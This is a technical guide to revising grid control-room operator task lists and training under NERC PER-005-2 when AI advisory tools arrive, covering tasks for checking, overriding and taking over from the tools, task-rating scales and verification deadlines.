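A company can properly retire an entry when three conditions hold together:

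- Operators no longer do any of the work it describes, in normal operation or in an emergency.
- They would not have to do it if the tool failed, either because an independent system would take over or because the work could wait without affecting reliability.
- Other entries cover any result that the company still has to ensure, and any supervision that the tool needs.

Few entries will meet all three, and those that do will mostly describe a method the company has abandoned rather than a result the grid still needs. For example, the company can stop forecasting load from a similar past day once a second program with its own weather feed is in place, but it still has to keep voltage within limits, whatever tools it uses.

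During restoration, operators have to estimate how much load will come back as they reconnect each part of the network, and a forecasting model trained on ordinary days may be of little help. If operators learned to estimate load only in the forecasting lesson, the company should move that skill to a restoration entry before it deletes the forecasting entry.

The company should also write down its answers to the four questions, because the standard has no specific check on deletions. Before deleting the entry, the company can run a simulator exercise with the tool switched off. If the operators fall back on the old method, they still need it and the entry should stay.

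## Writing the tasks of supervising, checking and overriding a tool

When a company finds that a tool will create new work for its operators, it has to describe that work precisely enough for an assessor to tell whether an operator can do it. The company can use two established methods, hierarchical task analysis and cognitive task analysis, to describe the mental part of the work, which an observer can't see.

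### Breaking a goal into steps

In hierarchical task analysis, the analyst divides a goal into sub-goals, divides those again where necessary, and writes a plan for each level. The plan gives the order of the sub-goals and the conditions for skipping, repeating or abandoning them. The psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan, who introduced the method in 1967, also proposed that the analyst stop dividing a step when the probability of failing at it, multiplied by the severity of the failure, is acceptably low.

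Take the line with a limit of 500 MW that is carrying 540 MW and can do so for 30 minutes. The goal is the existing entry on the task list: "Given a System Operating Limit violation, return loading to within normal limits before the time allowed for that overload runs out." Without a tool, the analysis might have five steps:

1. Confirm that the overload is real.
2. Find a redispatch that would relieve it.
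3. Test the redispatch in a power-flow study.
4. Call the plants.
5. Confirm that loading is back within limits.

The plan is to do these in order and go back to step 2 if the test fails. When the company installs an advisory tool that recommends a redispatch, only step 2 changes, but the plan needs new branches. If the tool has used bad data, the operator has to discard its answer and find a redispatch herself. If the study shows a problem, she can change the recommendation or start again. The checking, overriding and takeover tasks are on these branches, so an observer doesn't see them on an ordinary day, when everything works.

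A study of operators using a real tool shows how easily an analyst can miss the tasks of supervising, checking and overriding it. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has a control-room tool called GridOptions that proposes ways to prevent overloads in the next 24 hours. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded three senior operators using it and identified 20 steps: seven of perceiving, seven of deciding and six of acting. All six actions take place in the software, and most only open another view. The exception is choosing the data source, which determines everything the operator sees afterwards.

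The 20 steps don't include testing a plan in other software or rejecting all the plans. The operators had little reason to do either, because the study included no cases of poor advice from the tool. A company that copied these steps onto its list would train people to use the tool but not to catch its mistakes.

### Finding out what operators notice

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for identifying the cues and judgments behind a decision. In a typical interview, an experienced operator recounts an incident, and the analyst then goes back through it, asking, for example, what the operator noticed first, what they expected to happen next, and what a new operator would have missed.

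Analysts can also ask operators to think aloud as they work. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, did this in two sessions in TenneT's control room and found that decisions depended strongly on the time available and on how predictable the situation was. For real-time overloads, they propose a design in which the operator first tells the tool which region to consider and gives it less than five minutes to answer. Setting these constraints is an extra task for the operator, and a mistake could exclude the best remedy.

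Interviews can also explain results that measurements leave unclear. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which one engineer with control room experience solved simulated grid problems with and without a neural network that recommended remedies. His completion times did not differ significantly, but this does not show that the tool left his work unchanged, because he reported that he had often disregarded its recommendations. They departed from normal operating practice and identified equipment by bus numbers instead of the substation names that operators know.

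Some findings should lead to a change in the tool rather than a new task. For example, displaying substation names is better than training every operator to translate bus numbers. These findings come from one person's experience with an early prototype, so they can't show how operators in general would behave.

Because the researchers were measuring the engineer's mental effort, they did not require him to think aloud. A company timing its operators should likewise ask the questions afterwards.

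Operators have no incidents to recount when a tool is new, so the analyst has to create one. She can replay a past overload on the simulator, plant an error in the tool's recommendation, pause the exercise and ask the operator what he has noticed. She learns as much from an operator who misses the error as from one who catches it, because the cue he overlooked may need to be added to the task statement or the display.

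### Which stages the tool takes over

In 2000, the human factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work that people share with automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

The redispatch tool collects readings from the grid, works out how each plant affects the overloaded line and selects a change in generation. It therefore takes over most of the first three stages and leaves the operator to call the plants. For each automated stage, the company can ask how an operator would discover a fault. In acquiring information, the tool might use an old reading; in analysis, it might misjudge network conditions that were absent from its training data; and in deciding, it might choose a redispatch that overloads a different line.

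Errors also carry forward from one step to the next. A tool that starts from an outdated reading can do everything else correctly and still recommend the wrong action, so an operator who asks only whether the recommendation looks sensible is checking too late.

GridOptions leaves all decisions and actions to people. It shows operators several plans with evidence for and against each, which its developers expect to reduce both blind acceptance and needless rejection. But all the plans come from the same data, so if the data are wrong, having several plans protects the operator no more than a single recommendation would.

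### How US nuclear guidance treats automation

Nuclear regulators describe this kind of work more explicitly than PER-005-2 does. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually called NUREG-0711, sets out how U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff review the human side of a plant's design.

Under this guidance, designers allocate each function to people, to machines or to both. When they give one to a machine, they also have to consider people's responsibility to monitor it, detect its failure or degradation, and take manual control. NRC then expects the task analysis to include:

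- monitoring automated systems that are important to safety, and using automated aids such as computer-based procedures
- identifying automation that has failed or degraded, and carrying out the backup response
- familiar tasks that people now perform in a significantly different way

A grid company could adopt all three for its own list. The last would catch a change in how a task is done, even when the list describes the task broadly, as in "Maintain voltage within limits".

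For each task, the analyst describes the alarms and information a person needs, the decision, the response, the communication with others, and the feedback that shows whether the action worked. The analyst also estimates how long the task takes and how many people it needs. For the most important actions, the designers compare the time required with the time available and add a margin. They may count only on alarms and displays that would be working in the scenario. In a control room, this rule means that operators should not have to depend on a tool to warn them of its own failure. FirstEnergy's operators depended on their alarm software in this way in 2003, and it had no way to alert them that it had stopped.

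NUREG-0711 applies to nuclear plants, so a grid company can use it only as a template. It also predates the current tools. Designers have to include the task of identifying degraded automation, but they must work out for themselves what degradation looks like in a learned model whose answers stay fluent and plausible.

### From one entry to eight

The following example, with invented times, applies these methods to the redispatch tool. The company keeps the old entry on the list, because operators still have to bring the loading down in time, and adds seven new entries.

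| Task | Condition | Action | Observable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the inputs | Given a recommendation for an overloaded line | Compare the flows, plant limits and outages that the tool used with current values | Finds every missing, old or conflicting value planted in the exercise within 1 minute |
| Recognize unfamiliar conditions | Given a recommendation and the tool's documented range | Compare present load and outages with that range | Correctly states whether the tool is within its range within 1 minute |
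| Check the recommendation | Given a recommendation that has passed both checks | Run a power-flow study in separate software, including the loss of further equipment | Identifies any remaining or new violation within 4 minutes |
| Accept, change or reject it | Given the results of the checks | Choose, and state the reason | The choice agrees with the results, and calls to the plants begin by minute 12 |
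| Switch the tool off | Given bad inputs or conditions outside the range | Disable the recommendations and tell the other desks | The display shows the tool as disabled, and each desk confirms within 1 minute |
| Solve the problem without it | Given an overload and no working tool | Find, study and carry out a redispatch | Loading returns to within limits in the time allowed, with no new violation |
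| Report the error | Given a wrong recommendation | Save the recommendation, inputs and study, and warn the next shift | An engineer can reproduce the case, and the next operator knows of it before taking over |

**Inputs.** As before, the tool recommends moving 90 MW from plant A to plant B, which should bring the line down to 495 MW. Suppose that it is using last night's figure for plant B, which can now raise its output by only 40 MW. With the same effects on the line per megawatt (0.35 for plant A and 0.15 for plant B), the flow would be:

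540 − (90 × 0.35) − (40 × 0.15) = 540 − 31.5 − 6 = 502.5 MW

The line would still be overloaded, and the area would be 50 MW short of generation. An operator who compares plant B's limit with its current value can see this before she calls anyone.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which deals with AI assistants for relieving overloads, notes that missing or erroneous data can be common on real grids. It also warns that changes in the data too small for a person to notice can mislead a learned model. Operators can't find such changes by comparing numbers, so the company can't rely on the input check alone.

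**Unfamiliar conditions.** An operator can't know from experience what was in a model's training data, so someone has to give her limits to compare with the present conditions. For example, she might be told that the developers trained the tool on loads between 6,000 and 13,000 MW with no more than two major lines out. If three lines are out, she knows that the recommendation is outside that range. If the vendor can't supply any limits, the company learns before installing the tool that nobody can perform this task.

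A recommendation within the range can still be unreliable. A load of 12,800 MW and two outages are each within these limits, but the training data may never have contained both at once. The tool could warn of this only if its designers have built in a measure of its uncertainty. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) lists such a measure among the things that GridOptions still needs.

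**The independent study.** Suppose that the inputs are correct and the conditions familiar, but the study shows a problem on a second line. That line has a limit of 300 MW and is carrying 280. Each extra megawatt from plant B adds 0.30 MW to it, so the recommendation would bring it to 307 MW. The operator can raise plant B by only 60 MW and take the other 30 MW from plant C, which doesn't affect the second line and takes 0.10 MW off the first for each megawatt:

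First line: 540 − 31.5 − (60 × 0.15) − (30 × 0.10) = 496.5 MW

Second line: 280 + (60 × 0.30) = 298 MW

Both lines are then within their limits. This is what "change" means in the entry on accepting, changing or rejecting. An operator can make such a change only if she understands how the plants affect the lines.

The study has to be independent of the tool. In the real-time design that Koster and colleagues propose, the same tool searches for a plan and presents the results that the operator evaluates. This is fast, but a flaw in the tool's model of the network could affect both the plan and its test. Separate software reduces this risk, but if both programs start from the same state estimate, neither will detect an error in it, which is another reason to check the inputs first.

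The calls and the changes in output take 18 minutes of the 30-minute limit, so the operator has to start calling by minute 12. She finishes checking the inputs and conditions at minute 2 and the study at minute 6, which leaves six minutes to spare if the study finds no problems. If it does find problems, she needs another five minutes to change the recommendation and study it again, so she finishes at minute 11.

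Starting again without the tool takes longer. If the operator needs eight minutes to switch it off and find a redispatch by hand, including a study, she has to abandon the tool by minute 4 to start calling by minute 12. If she first loses confidence in it at minute 6, she would not start calling until minute 14, two minutes too late. She would then need a faster remedy, such as one already prepared in the operating guide, or load shedding if nothing else will work in time.

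A single deadline of 12 minutes would hide this. The company should therefore train operators to decide by minute 4 whether they can use the tool, before spending time on the particular recommendation. It should also measure these times on the simulator. NRC accepts estimates from interviews and expert panels but wants designers to guard against bias, and operators may well underestimate how long a study takes when the phone is ringing.

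*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. An assessor has to test operators for both, because an operator who rejects all advice would pass a test for misuse alone.

**Switching off.** Operators need to be able to switch a tool off. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists manual control in the event of a malfunction as one of six conditions for operators to accept a new tool. For an advisory tool, the entry includes telling the other desks, because a colleague may be looking at the same recommendation that the operator has decided to ignore.

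**Reporting** is the entry that least clearly belongs on the list. Writing the full report is not a Real-time task, because engineers can investigate the error next week. Warning the next shift is a Real-time task, because the next operator may receive the same bad recommendation tonight. Saving the data may also be one if the system will soon overwrite them. A company could reasonably list those two actions and leave the rest to an ordinary procedure.

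### Why "monitor the tool" fails as an entry

A task list needs more than the single entry "Monitor the redispatch tool," though that would be the quickest way to cover all this. The entry has no condition that starts the task, no action that an assessor can see and no standard. An operator who watched the screen for an entire shift and missed every error would arguably have completed the task.

A good task entry can include monitoring. Cassiadoro and colleagues' nine generic reliability-related tasks include monitoring System Operating Limits and responding when the grid exceeds them. Unlike "monitor the tool", that entry specifies a threshold and a response.

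People are also poor at monitoring something that is nearly always right. Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that monotonous tasks can leave staff with too little mental activity and raise the risk of error. More frequent prompts may make the problem worse. According to *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025), frequent or low-value alerts can desensitize people until they approve outputs without adequate scrutiny. If a company required operators to click "reviewed" every ten minutes, they would probably click without reviewing much.

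To repair the entry, the company can ask what an operator might see that would call for action, and what she should then do. The table already contains most of the answers for the redispatch tool. It doesn't cover a tool that has silently stopped, because it begins with a recommendation and a stopped tool makes none. The company could add this condition to the entry on switching the tool off: "Given that the tool's latest update is more than ten minutes old, treat it as failed." A separate program can check the age of the latest update and raise an alarm when it passes ten minutes. The operator would then respond to that alarm and confirm at the start of each shift that it works.

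### How well people catch wrong recommendations

Companies would write better entries if they knew how often System Operators accept bad advice from a tool. Viebahn and colleagues' recent study of GridOptions included all eight of the tool's users, but it did not measure this because it did not test poor recommendations. The operators completed most of 11 sub-tasks without help, which shows that they could use the software.

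In *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) gave operations engineering staff a series of problems on a standard test grid, some with an AI recommender available, and scored the cost and risk of the actions taken. A person working with the recommender did better than the recommender alone in 83 percent of scenarios. People evidently improved on what the tool offered, which supports the entry on changing or rejecting a recommendation.

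The person with the recommender scored as well as or better than a person without it in 57 percent of scenarios, and worse in the other 43 percent. That is a good reason to keep an entry in the task list for solving the problem without the tool. However, the scores measure the quality of the remedy, not how many errors anyone caught.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the predictions were most wrong, it fell by more than 100 percent on the researchers' measure, even when participants also saw data that did not support the prediction.

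Most of the participants were students, and the experiment concerned patients rather than overloaded lines, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a control room. But the experiment is evidence against writing a task that an operator could complete by reading the tool's own explanation. The entry in the table requires the operator to produce a separate study, whose result could contradict the tool.

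A company can test whether its own operators over-rely on a tool by planting errors in the tool's recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medical decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers chose that balance to detect over-reliance without making people distrust the system, and they put the errors in borderline cases to make them realistic. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's simulated control room would suit a similar test with grid operators. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) presents a program there that combines operator training with human factors studies.

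An operator who accepts all 12 recommendations, including the three wrong ones, still scores 75 percent, so the company should count wrong recommendations caught and correct ones rejected separately. Three errors are too few to judge one person, because an operator who catches only half of all errors will still catch all three about one time in eight. With 30 operators, the company has 90 chances to see an error caught or missed, which is enough to show whether the group has a problem with a particular kind of error. Even then, operators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do on a quiet night shift.

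### Knowledge and habits that are not tasks

NERC's 2024 white paper raised the danger that operators will get into the habit of accepting a tool's output without examining it. Resisting that habit is important, but it isn't a task, because it has no beginning or end and an assessor can't watch someone do it. The same is true of some other things a company would want to teach about the redispatch tool.

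| What the company wants operators to have | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how a model learns from past data | Background for recognizing unfamiliar conditions; not a task |
| Knowledge of this tool's limits | The entry on unfamiliar conditions |
| Ability to interpret a confidence figure | The entry on accepting, changing or rejecting |
| Resistance to accepting advice out of habit | Not a task; planted errors in exercises on checking and deciding |
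| Skill in redispatching by hand | The entry on solving the problem without the tool |
| A suitable level of trust | Not a task; the rates of misuse and disuse give some indication |

Items that don't qualify as tasks can still go into the training materials. For example, a lesson on how models learn is easy to justify if it helps operators perform a listed task. A company should question any lesson it can't connect to a listed task, because either the lesson is unnecessary or the list is missing a task.

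Trust is the easiest of these to misjudge. A questionnaire can measure how much operators trust a tool, but high trust is desirable only if the tool is reliable. The eight operators at TenneT rated their trust in GridOptions at a moderate 69 out of 100 on average. Nobody can tell whether that is too high or too low without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

### Whether the list becomes too long to train

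Replacing one entry with eight could overload the training department. For a company with 30 operators, seven new entries mean 210 verifications within six months for a single tool, and five such tools would mean 1,050.

There is less work than the number of verifications suggests, because one exercise can cover several entries. In the first exercise, the inputs and conditions are fine but the recommendation would overload a second line, so the operator does both checks, runs the study and makes the decision. In the second, plant B's limit is out of date, so the operator has to find the bad value, switch the tool off, relieve the overload by hand and warn the next shift. Two 45-minute exercises, including discussion, take 30 operators a total of 45 hours, or less than two hours a week over six months. Seven exercises of the same length would take 157.5 hours.

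Combined exercises are also more realistic. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that during an event, operators commonly perform several tasks at about the same time, with different deadlines, and have to decide which to do first. An operator who can do each check on its own may still run out of time when she has to do them all together.

The assessor needs a separate line on the check sheet for each entry. Otherwise an operator who skips the input check could still pass by bringing the loading down in time, if the inputs happened to be right.

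The objection is partly right, because a company with five tools should not automatically write 35 entries. If all five take their data from the same platform and have the same off switch, one entry on switching off may cover them all, with the differences explained in the training materials. A tool that only drafts reports may need no entries. The company can also group the seven entries under the old entry to keep the list readable, much as PJM groups smaller items under its terminal tasks.

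The company can merge entries when the same action and the same standard would satisfy both, but should keep them separate when an operator could pass one and fail the other. For example, if two tools fail in different ways, an operator who can recognize one failure has not shown that she can recognize the other.

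## Rating the new tasks and deciding how often to train them

PER-005-2 requires a company to verify only once that each operator can do a new task. That may be enough for a task the operator does every day, but a takeover task may not come up for years. To decide which tasks need repeated training, a company can rate each one for frequency, importance and difficulty, as nuclear plants do. It has to combine the ratings carefully, because adding them up can give a takeover task a low priority just as operators begin to forget how to do it.

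### Three scales from 1 to 5

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Attachment 3 Task Rating System* (1994), part of its training handbook, contains these scales:

| Rating | Frequency | Importance (result of doing the task badly) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once a year | Negligible: no difference to the plant | Very easy |
| 2 | Every 5 to 12 months | Undesirable: a system or process may become less reliable | Somewhat easy |
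| 3 | Every 3 weeks to 4 months | Serious: may require an unusual occurrence report | Moderately difficult |
| 4 | Every 1 to 2 weeks | Severe: may lead to an alert, a class of nuclear emergency | Very difficult |
| 5 | More than once a week | Extremely severe: may cause a serious injury or site emergency | Extremely difficult |

A grid company would have to rewrite the importance scale. This scale gives only a 2 to a task that could make a system less reliable, and every task on a reliability-related list could do that, so no task would rate a 1. The company could use 1 for a problem that soon corrects itself, 2 for a reduced safety margin, 3 for a violated operating limit, 4 for customers losing power, and 5 for a cascading outage or serious injury.

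It should also print the frequency scale on the rating form. The sample questionnaire in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Section II -- Task Statements* (1994) uses a slightly different scale, on which a task that comes up three or four times a year rates a 2 instead of a 3.

Raters must decide for themselves what "very difficult" means on the difficulty scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Analysis phase of systematic approach to training (SAT) for nuclear plant personnel* (2000) includes a procedure from the Beaver Valley nuclear plant, where Duquesne Light tried to define difficulty more exactly. On Duquesne's scale, a task that takes a lot of thought but little motor coordination rates a 4, and only a task that takes a lot of both rates a 5. Judging a tool's recommendation takes almost no motor coordination, so it could not rate a 5 however hard it was.

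The frequency of supervisory tasks is easy to misjudge. Suppose the redispatch tool gives 30 operators 1,000 recommendations a year, 20 of them wrong. Each operator checks about 33 a year, or one every 11 days, so checking recommendations rates a 4 for frequency. But each operator sees a wrong one only once every 18 months or so, so catching a wrong one rates a 1. The company should use the rating of 1 when it decides how much practice operators need, because checking good recommendations gives them little practice at catching bad ones.

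### Sorting tasks by their ratings

In the U.S. Department of Energy's method, the company averages each task's ratings on each scale and uses a decision tree to put the task in one of three groups:

- **No train:** people can learn the task on the job, without formal training.
- **Train:** people need formal training, for example in a classroom or on a simulator.
- **Overtrain:** people need formal training and then periodic practice.

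Each site sets its own cut-offs. Importance and difficulty normally count for more than frequency, and a committee of trainers, experts and managers reviews the result.

The U.S. Department of Energy is inconsistent about how a task's frequency should affect training. Its main handbook describes a scale from difficult, important and frequent tasks to easy, less important and infrequent ones, which suggests that rare tasks need less training. Its table-top handbook, however, recommends repeated training for critical tasks that people do so rarely that they may forget how to do them.

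Both views make sense because frequency affects two separate decisions. Daily use makes a task more worth teaching, but it also removes the need for refresher training. For a takeover task, the company is trying to preserve a skill, so the table-top handbook is the better guide.

Duquesne's ratings for its radiation technicians follow the same logic. Duquesne rated both writing a radiation work permit and calibrating one type of radiation monitor 4 for difficulty and 3 for importance. It rated the permit task 5 for frequency and put it in the group for initial training. It rated the calibration task 1 for frequency and put it in the group for retraining, even though that task's ratings add up to only 8, against 12 for the permit task. The practical difference may have been small, since the plant's records list a 42-month retraining interval for both.

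The plant used judgment as well as the ratings to group tasks. Operating underwater radiation survey equipment and leak-testing respirators had identical ratings but ended up in different groups. Under Duquesne's procedure, managers could adjust the cut-offs and experts could consider other factors, such as whether a task had a detailed written procedure.

The table-top handbook also has a "pre-train" group for tasks that people learn shortly before they need them. These tasks come up once every two and a half to five years or more, and there has to be time for training beforehand. Pre-training could work if a vendor plans to shut down a tool for an upgrade next month, but it won't work if the tool fails without warning.

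The IAEA notes that some plants also rate tasks by how long they can wait before the operator must act. An operator who has four hours to replace a failed forecast can read the procedure first, but an operator who has ten minutes needs to know the procedure for stopping a falling voltage already.

### One task before and after a tool arrives

This example uses invented ratings for the entry "Given a falling voltage, switch in a capacitor bank before the voltage reaches its lower limit." Before the company has a voltage controller, operators do this several times a week and find it somewhat easy. After the controller takes over the switching, operators do it only when the controller is off. They are out of practice and first have to work out what the controller has already done.

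| | Before the controller | Takeover task afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 5 | 1 |
| Importance | 4 | 4 |
| Difficulty | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 8 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2.67 |

If the company trains operators only on tasks with an average rating of at least 3, it would train them on this task while they do it every week and stop once they hardly ever do it. A higher difficulty rating can't fully offset the four-point drop in frequency, because difficulty would have to rise from 2 to 6 to keep the total at 11, and the scale ends at 5.

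Giving importance and difficulty double weight helps somewhat:

Before: (5 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 2) ÷ 5 = 3.4

After: (1 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 3) ÷ 5 = 3.0

The takeover task now just meets the cutoff, but it still scores lower than the old task because any scoring method that adds points for frequency gives rare tasks lower priority for training.

A decision tree avoids this. Here is a simple one, with invented cut-offs:

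1. Is importance at least 3? If not, give initial training if difficulty is at least 3, and no formal training otherwise.
2. Is difficulty at least 3? If not, give initial training only.
3. Is frequency 2 or lower? If so, give initial and repeated training. If not, give initial training only.

The old task has an importance of 4 but a difficulty of only 2, so it gets initial training. The takeover task has an importance of 4, a difficulty of 3 and a frequency of 1, so it gets repeated training.

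The result depends heavily on the difficulty rating. If operators rated the takeover task 2 for difficulty, or their ratings averaged 2.9, it would get only initial training. A company could guard against this by giving repeated training on every rare task rated 4 or 5 for importance, however easy it seems. Duquesne's retraining group included at least one fairly easy task, disposing of samples taken after an accident, which rated 2 for difficulty, 3 for importance and 1 for frequency.

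### Why taking over is harder than the old task

Research on automation supports a higher difficulty rating for the takeover task. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task at five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. An expert system provided the automation and then failed. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well than those who had worked manually, and this was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had changed from working actively to watching passively.

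*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study, concerns skill rather than awareness. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for finding growths in the bowel, and looked only at examinations the doctors did without the tool. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. This was not a controlled experiment, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

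The navigation experiment suggests that raters should judge difficulty by imagining that they take over during an event, when the voltage is already falling, rather than start a quiet shift without the controller. The colonoscopy study suggests that a rating could be out of date within months, even for experienced staff. Neither study involved grid operators, so they can't show whether a difficulty of 2 should become a 3 or a 5.

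### Who can rate a task that operators no longer do

The department's questionnaire has workers mark a zero for any task that isn't their responsibility. They are supposed to rate tasks they are responsible for even if they have never done them, such as responding to an emergency. The company therefore has to assign the takeover task before it sends out the form, or operators may reasonably mark a zero because the controller now does the switching. If ten operators rate the task's importance as 4 and ten mark a zero, including the zeros lowers the average from 4 to 2. The company should leave the zeros out and ask those operators why they thought the task wasn't theirs.

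Even the operators who do rate the task become less reliable judges over time. Operators who used to switch banks every week may remember it as easy because they were in practice, and those who joined after the controller arrived can only guess because they have never done it. If 30 operators have done the task by hand and the company replaces five of them each year, none will be left after six years.

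Six years is also a realistic gap between ratings. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Training Task List Reviews* (2016) recommended that US nuclear plants repeat these ratings every six years instead of every two, to reduce paperwork. That may be reasonable for stable work, but a company could install a tool a month after rating its tasks and then rely on the old ratings for almost six years. The savings also seem modest, judging by Duquesne, where checking a list of 324 tasks every two years took about 13 person-days.

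Raters may also have a personal interest in the result. *Step 6*, a U.S. Department of Energy guide for people who run table-top sessions, advises against telling the group how its choices will affect training. Groups that knew often ignored the criteria and picked the answer that would let them avoid a course. The facilitator therefore has them sort tasks into colored boxes and explains the colors afterwards. This probably works only once with the same people, which is another reason to look for evidence besides opinions.

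### Using records and simulator trials

**Frequency.** The tool's outage log shows how often operators had to take over. Suppose the controller was off many times last year, but the voltage needed manual switching during only three of those outages. That is once every four months for the company, which rates a 3. But if one of the 30 operators handles each takeover, each operator does so about once every ten years, which rates a 1. The company should use the rating for the individual operator, because operators forget how to do tasks they rarely perform themselves.

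**Importance.** Event records show what happened when someone did the task late or badly. If there are few such events, engineers can simulate a past voltage problem with nobody switching in a bank. They should assume the controller is off, because the task exists only then.

To rate difficulty, the company can run an unannounced simulator exercise in which the controller fails while voltage is falling, and count how many operators restore the voltage in time. It could assign, for example, a 2 if at least 90 percent succeed, a 3 if 70 to 89 percent do, a 4 if 50 to 69 percent do, and a 5 if fewer than half do. If 28 of 30 operators succeed at manual switching before the controller is installed, and a year later 21 of 30 succeed at taking over from it, difficulty has risen from 2 to 3. The company has to run the first trial before it installs the controller, because it cannot measure afterwards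 how well operators did while they were in practice.

A simulator exercise can make the task seem easier than it is if operators expect the failure, or harder if the displays differ from those in the control room. The company can compare the results with any real takeovers, although there will be few.

### Choosing the interval

A decision tree can show that a task needs repeated training, but not how often. Duquesne set most of its technicians' retraining intervals at 42 months and some at 36 or 24, and tasks with very different ratings often had the same interval. These intervals are a poor guide to how quickly a grid operator forgets how to control voltage, though they may have suited the plant's schedule.

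A company with 30 operators can measure how long they can still take over from a tool after training by training them all, then testing ten after six months, another ten after 12 and the last ten after 18. If ten, nine and six succeed, respectively, and the company wants at least nine in ten to be able to take over, it should repeat the training every year. With groups this small, one operator's bad day changes a group's success rate by ten percentage points, so the company should treat the interval as provisional and keep testing.

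Operators can also practice on the job if the company switches the controller off for an hour on quiet afternoons. If each operator does this once every three months, the frequency rating rises from 1 to 3. However, the U.S. Department of Energy recommends on-the-job training only where it doesn't interfere with operations, and practicing on a quiet afternoon prepares operators poorly for a storm. The department recommends simulators for tasks that rarely come up in normal work or that involve diagnosing problems under stress, and many takeovers will meet both conditions.

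### Ratings should not decide what goes on the list

Unlike PER-005-2, the department's handbook lets a company list a task and then decide that nobody needs formal training in it. The company keeps the task in a separate section of its records, along with any related reference material.

PER-005-2 has no such category, because its training and verification requirements cover every task on the list. An easy task may need only a page of instructions and a supervisor who watches the operator do it, since NERC's guidelines allow operators to show their ability either in training or on the job. But the company can't skip the verification, even if the task has a low rating.

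A company that wants to reduce its training load might therefore apply the ratings earlier and leave low-scoring tasks off the list. The takeover task in the illustration, with an average of 2.67, would fall below a cut-off of 3 and be left off, and the company might discover the mistake only when the controller failed.

A wrong rating does less damage if the company uses it only to set the training interval. Operators might practice voltage control every three years when they need to practice every year, but each will have shown at least once that they can do it. The task also stays in the program the company evaluates each year, so a poor result in an exercise can lead to a shorter interval.

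PJM defines a reliability-related task without regard to its frequency or difficulty, so importance is the only one of the three ratings that affects whether a task belongs on the list. This supports deciding whether to list a task separately from how often to train it.

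## Keeping the list current when the tool changes

A vendor may retrain a tool's model after a company has listed the right tasks for the tool and trained everyone on them. To keep up with such changes, PER-005-2 requires the company to review its list each calendar year and to verify within six months that its operators can perform a new or modified task. The wording is unclear about when the six months begin.

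### How long operators can use a tool before anyone checks them

Suppose a transmission operator reviews its task list on January 11, 2027, and a redispatch tool goes live on March 1. As in the earlier illustration, the tool makes 1,000 recommendations a year, 20 of them wrong. The company has not yet added the task of checking the recommendations to its list.

Under part 3.1, the six months run from the "modification or addition" of a task. The operators' work changed on March 1, so the company has until September 1 to complete the verification. But in the severity table for the same rule, NERC counts the six months from a modification to the task *list*. Under that wording, the six months don't start until the company edits the list.

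The deadline for updating the list is also debatable, because part 1.1.1 requires an update only "if necessary". The company could argue that its January review met the requirement for 2027 and that its next review is due by the end of 2028. An auditor could reply that an update became necessary in March 2027, so the company had to make it that year.

| Reading | Last day to change the list | Last day to verify operators | Time in use before verification | Wrong recommendations by then |
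|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months from the change in the work | None separate from verification | September 1, 2027 | 6 months | About 10 |
| Six months from the change to the list, which is due in the year the need arises | December 31, 2027 | June 30, 2028 | 16 months | About 27 |
| Six months from the change to the list, which can wait for the next review | December 31, 2028 | June 30, 2029 | 28 months | About 47 |

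The first reading is the strongest, because the requirement refers to the task and the severity table only grades violations of the requirement. In December 2013, NERC's drafting team added that companies must verify their staff within six months of the change and can't wait for the annual review. This doesn't quite settle which reading is right, because the team was answering comments about changes to task lists and may have meant a change to the list.

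Alberta's version of the standard has the same six-month rule. The *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, issued in April 2026 by AESO, the province's grid operator, has auditors count the six months from the "effective date" of the modification or addition. That could be the date the work changed or the date the company put on the new entry. A company should plan for September 1, since it would be hard to defend leaving its operators unchecked until 2029.

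Even six months is a long time, because under part 3.1 an operator could start using the tool on March 1 and not have to show until August that she can catch its mistakes. Alberta's auditors also check that the company verified operators before they began working independently. This check belongs to the basic verification requirement, so it is probably meant more for new operators than for new tools, but it is a better model for introducing a tool than the six-month limit.

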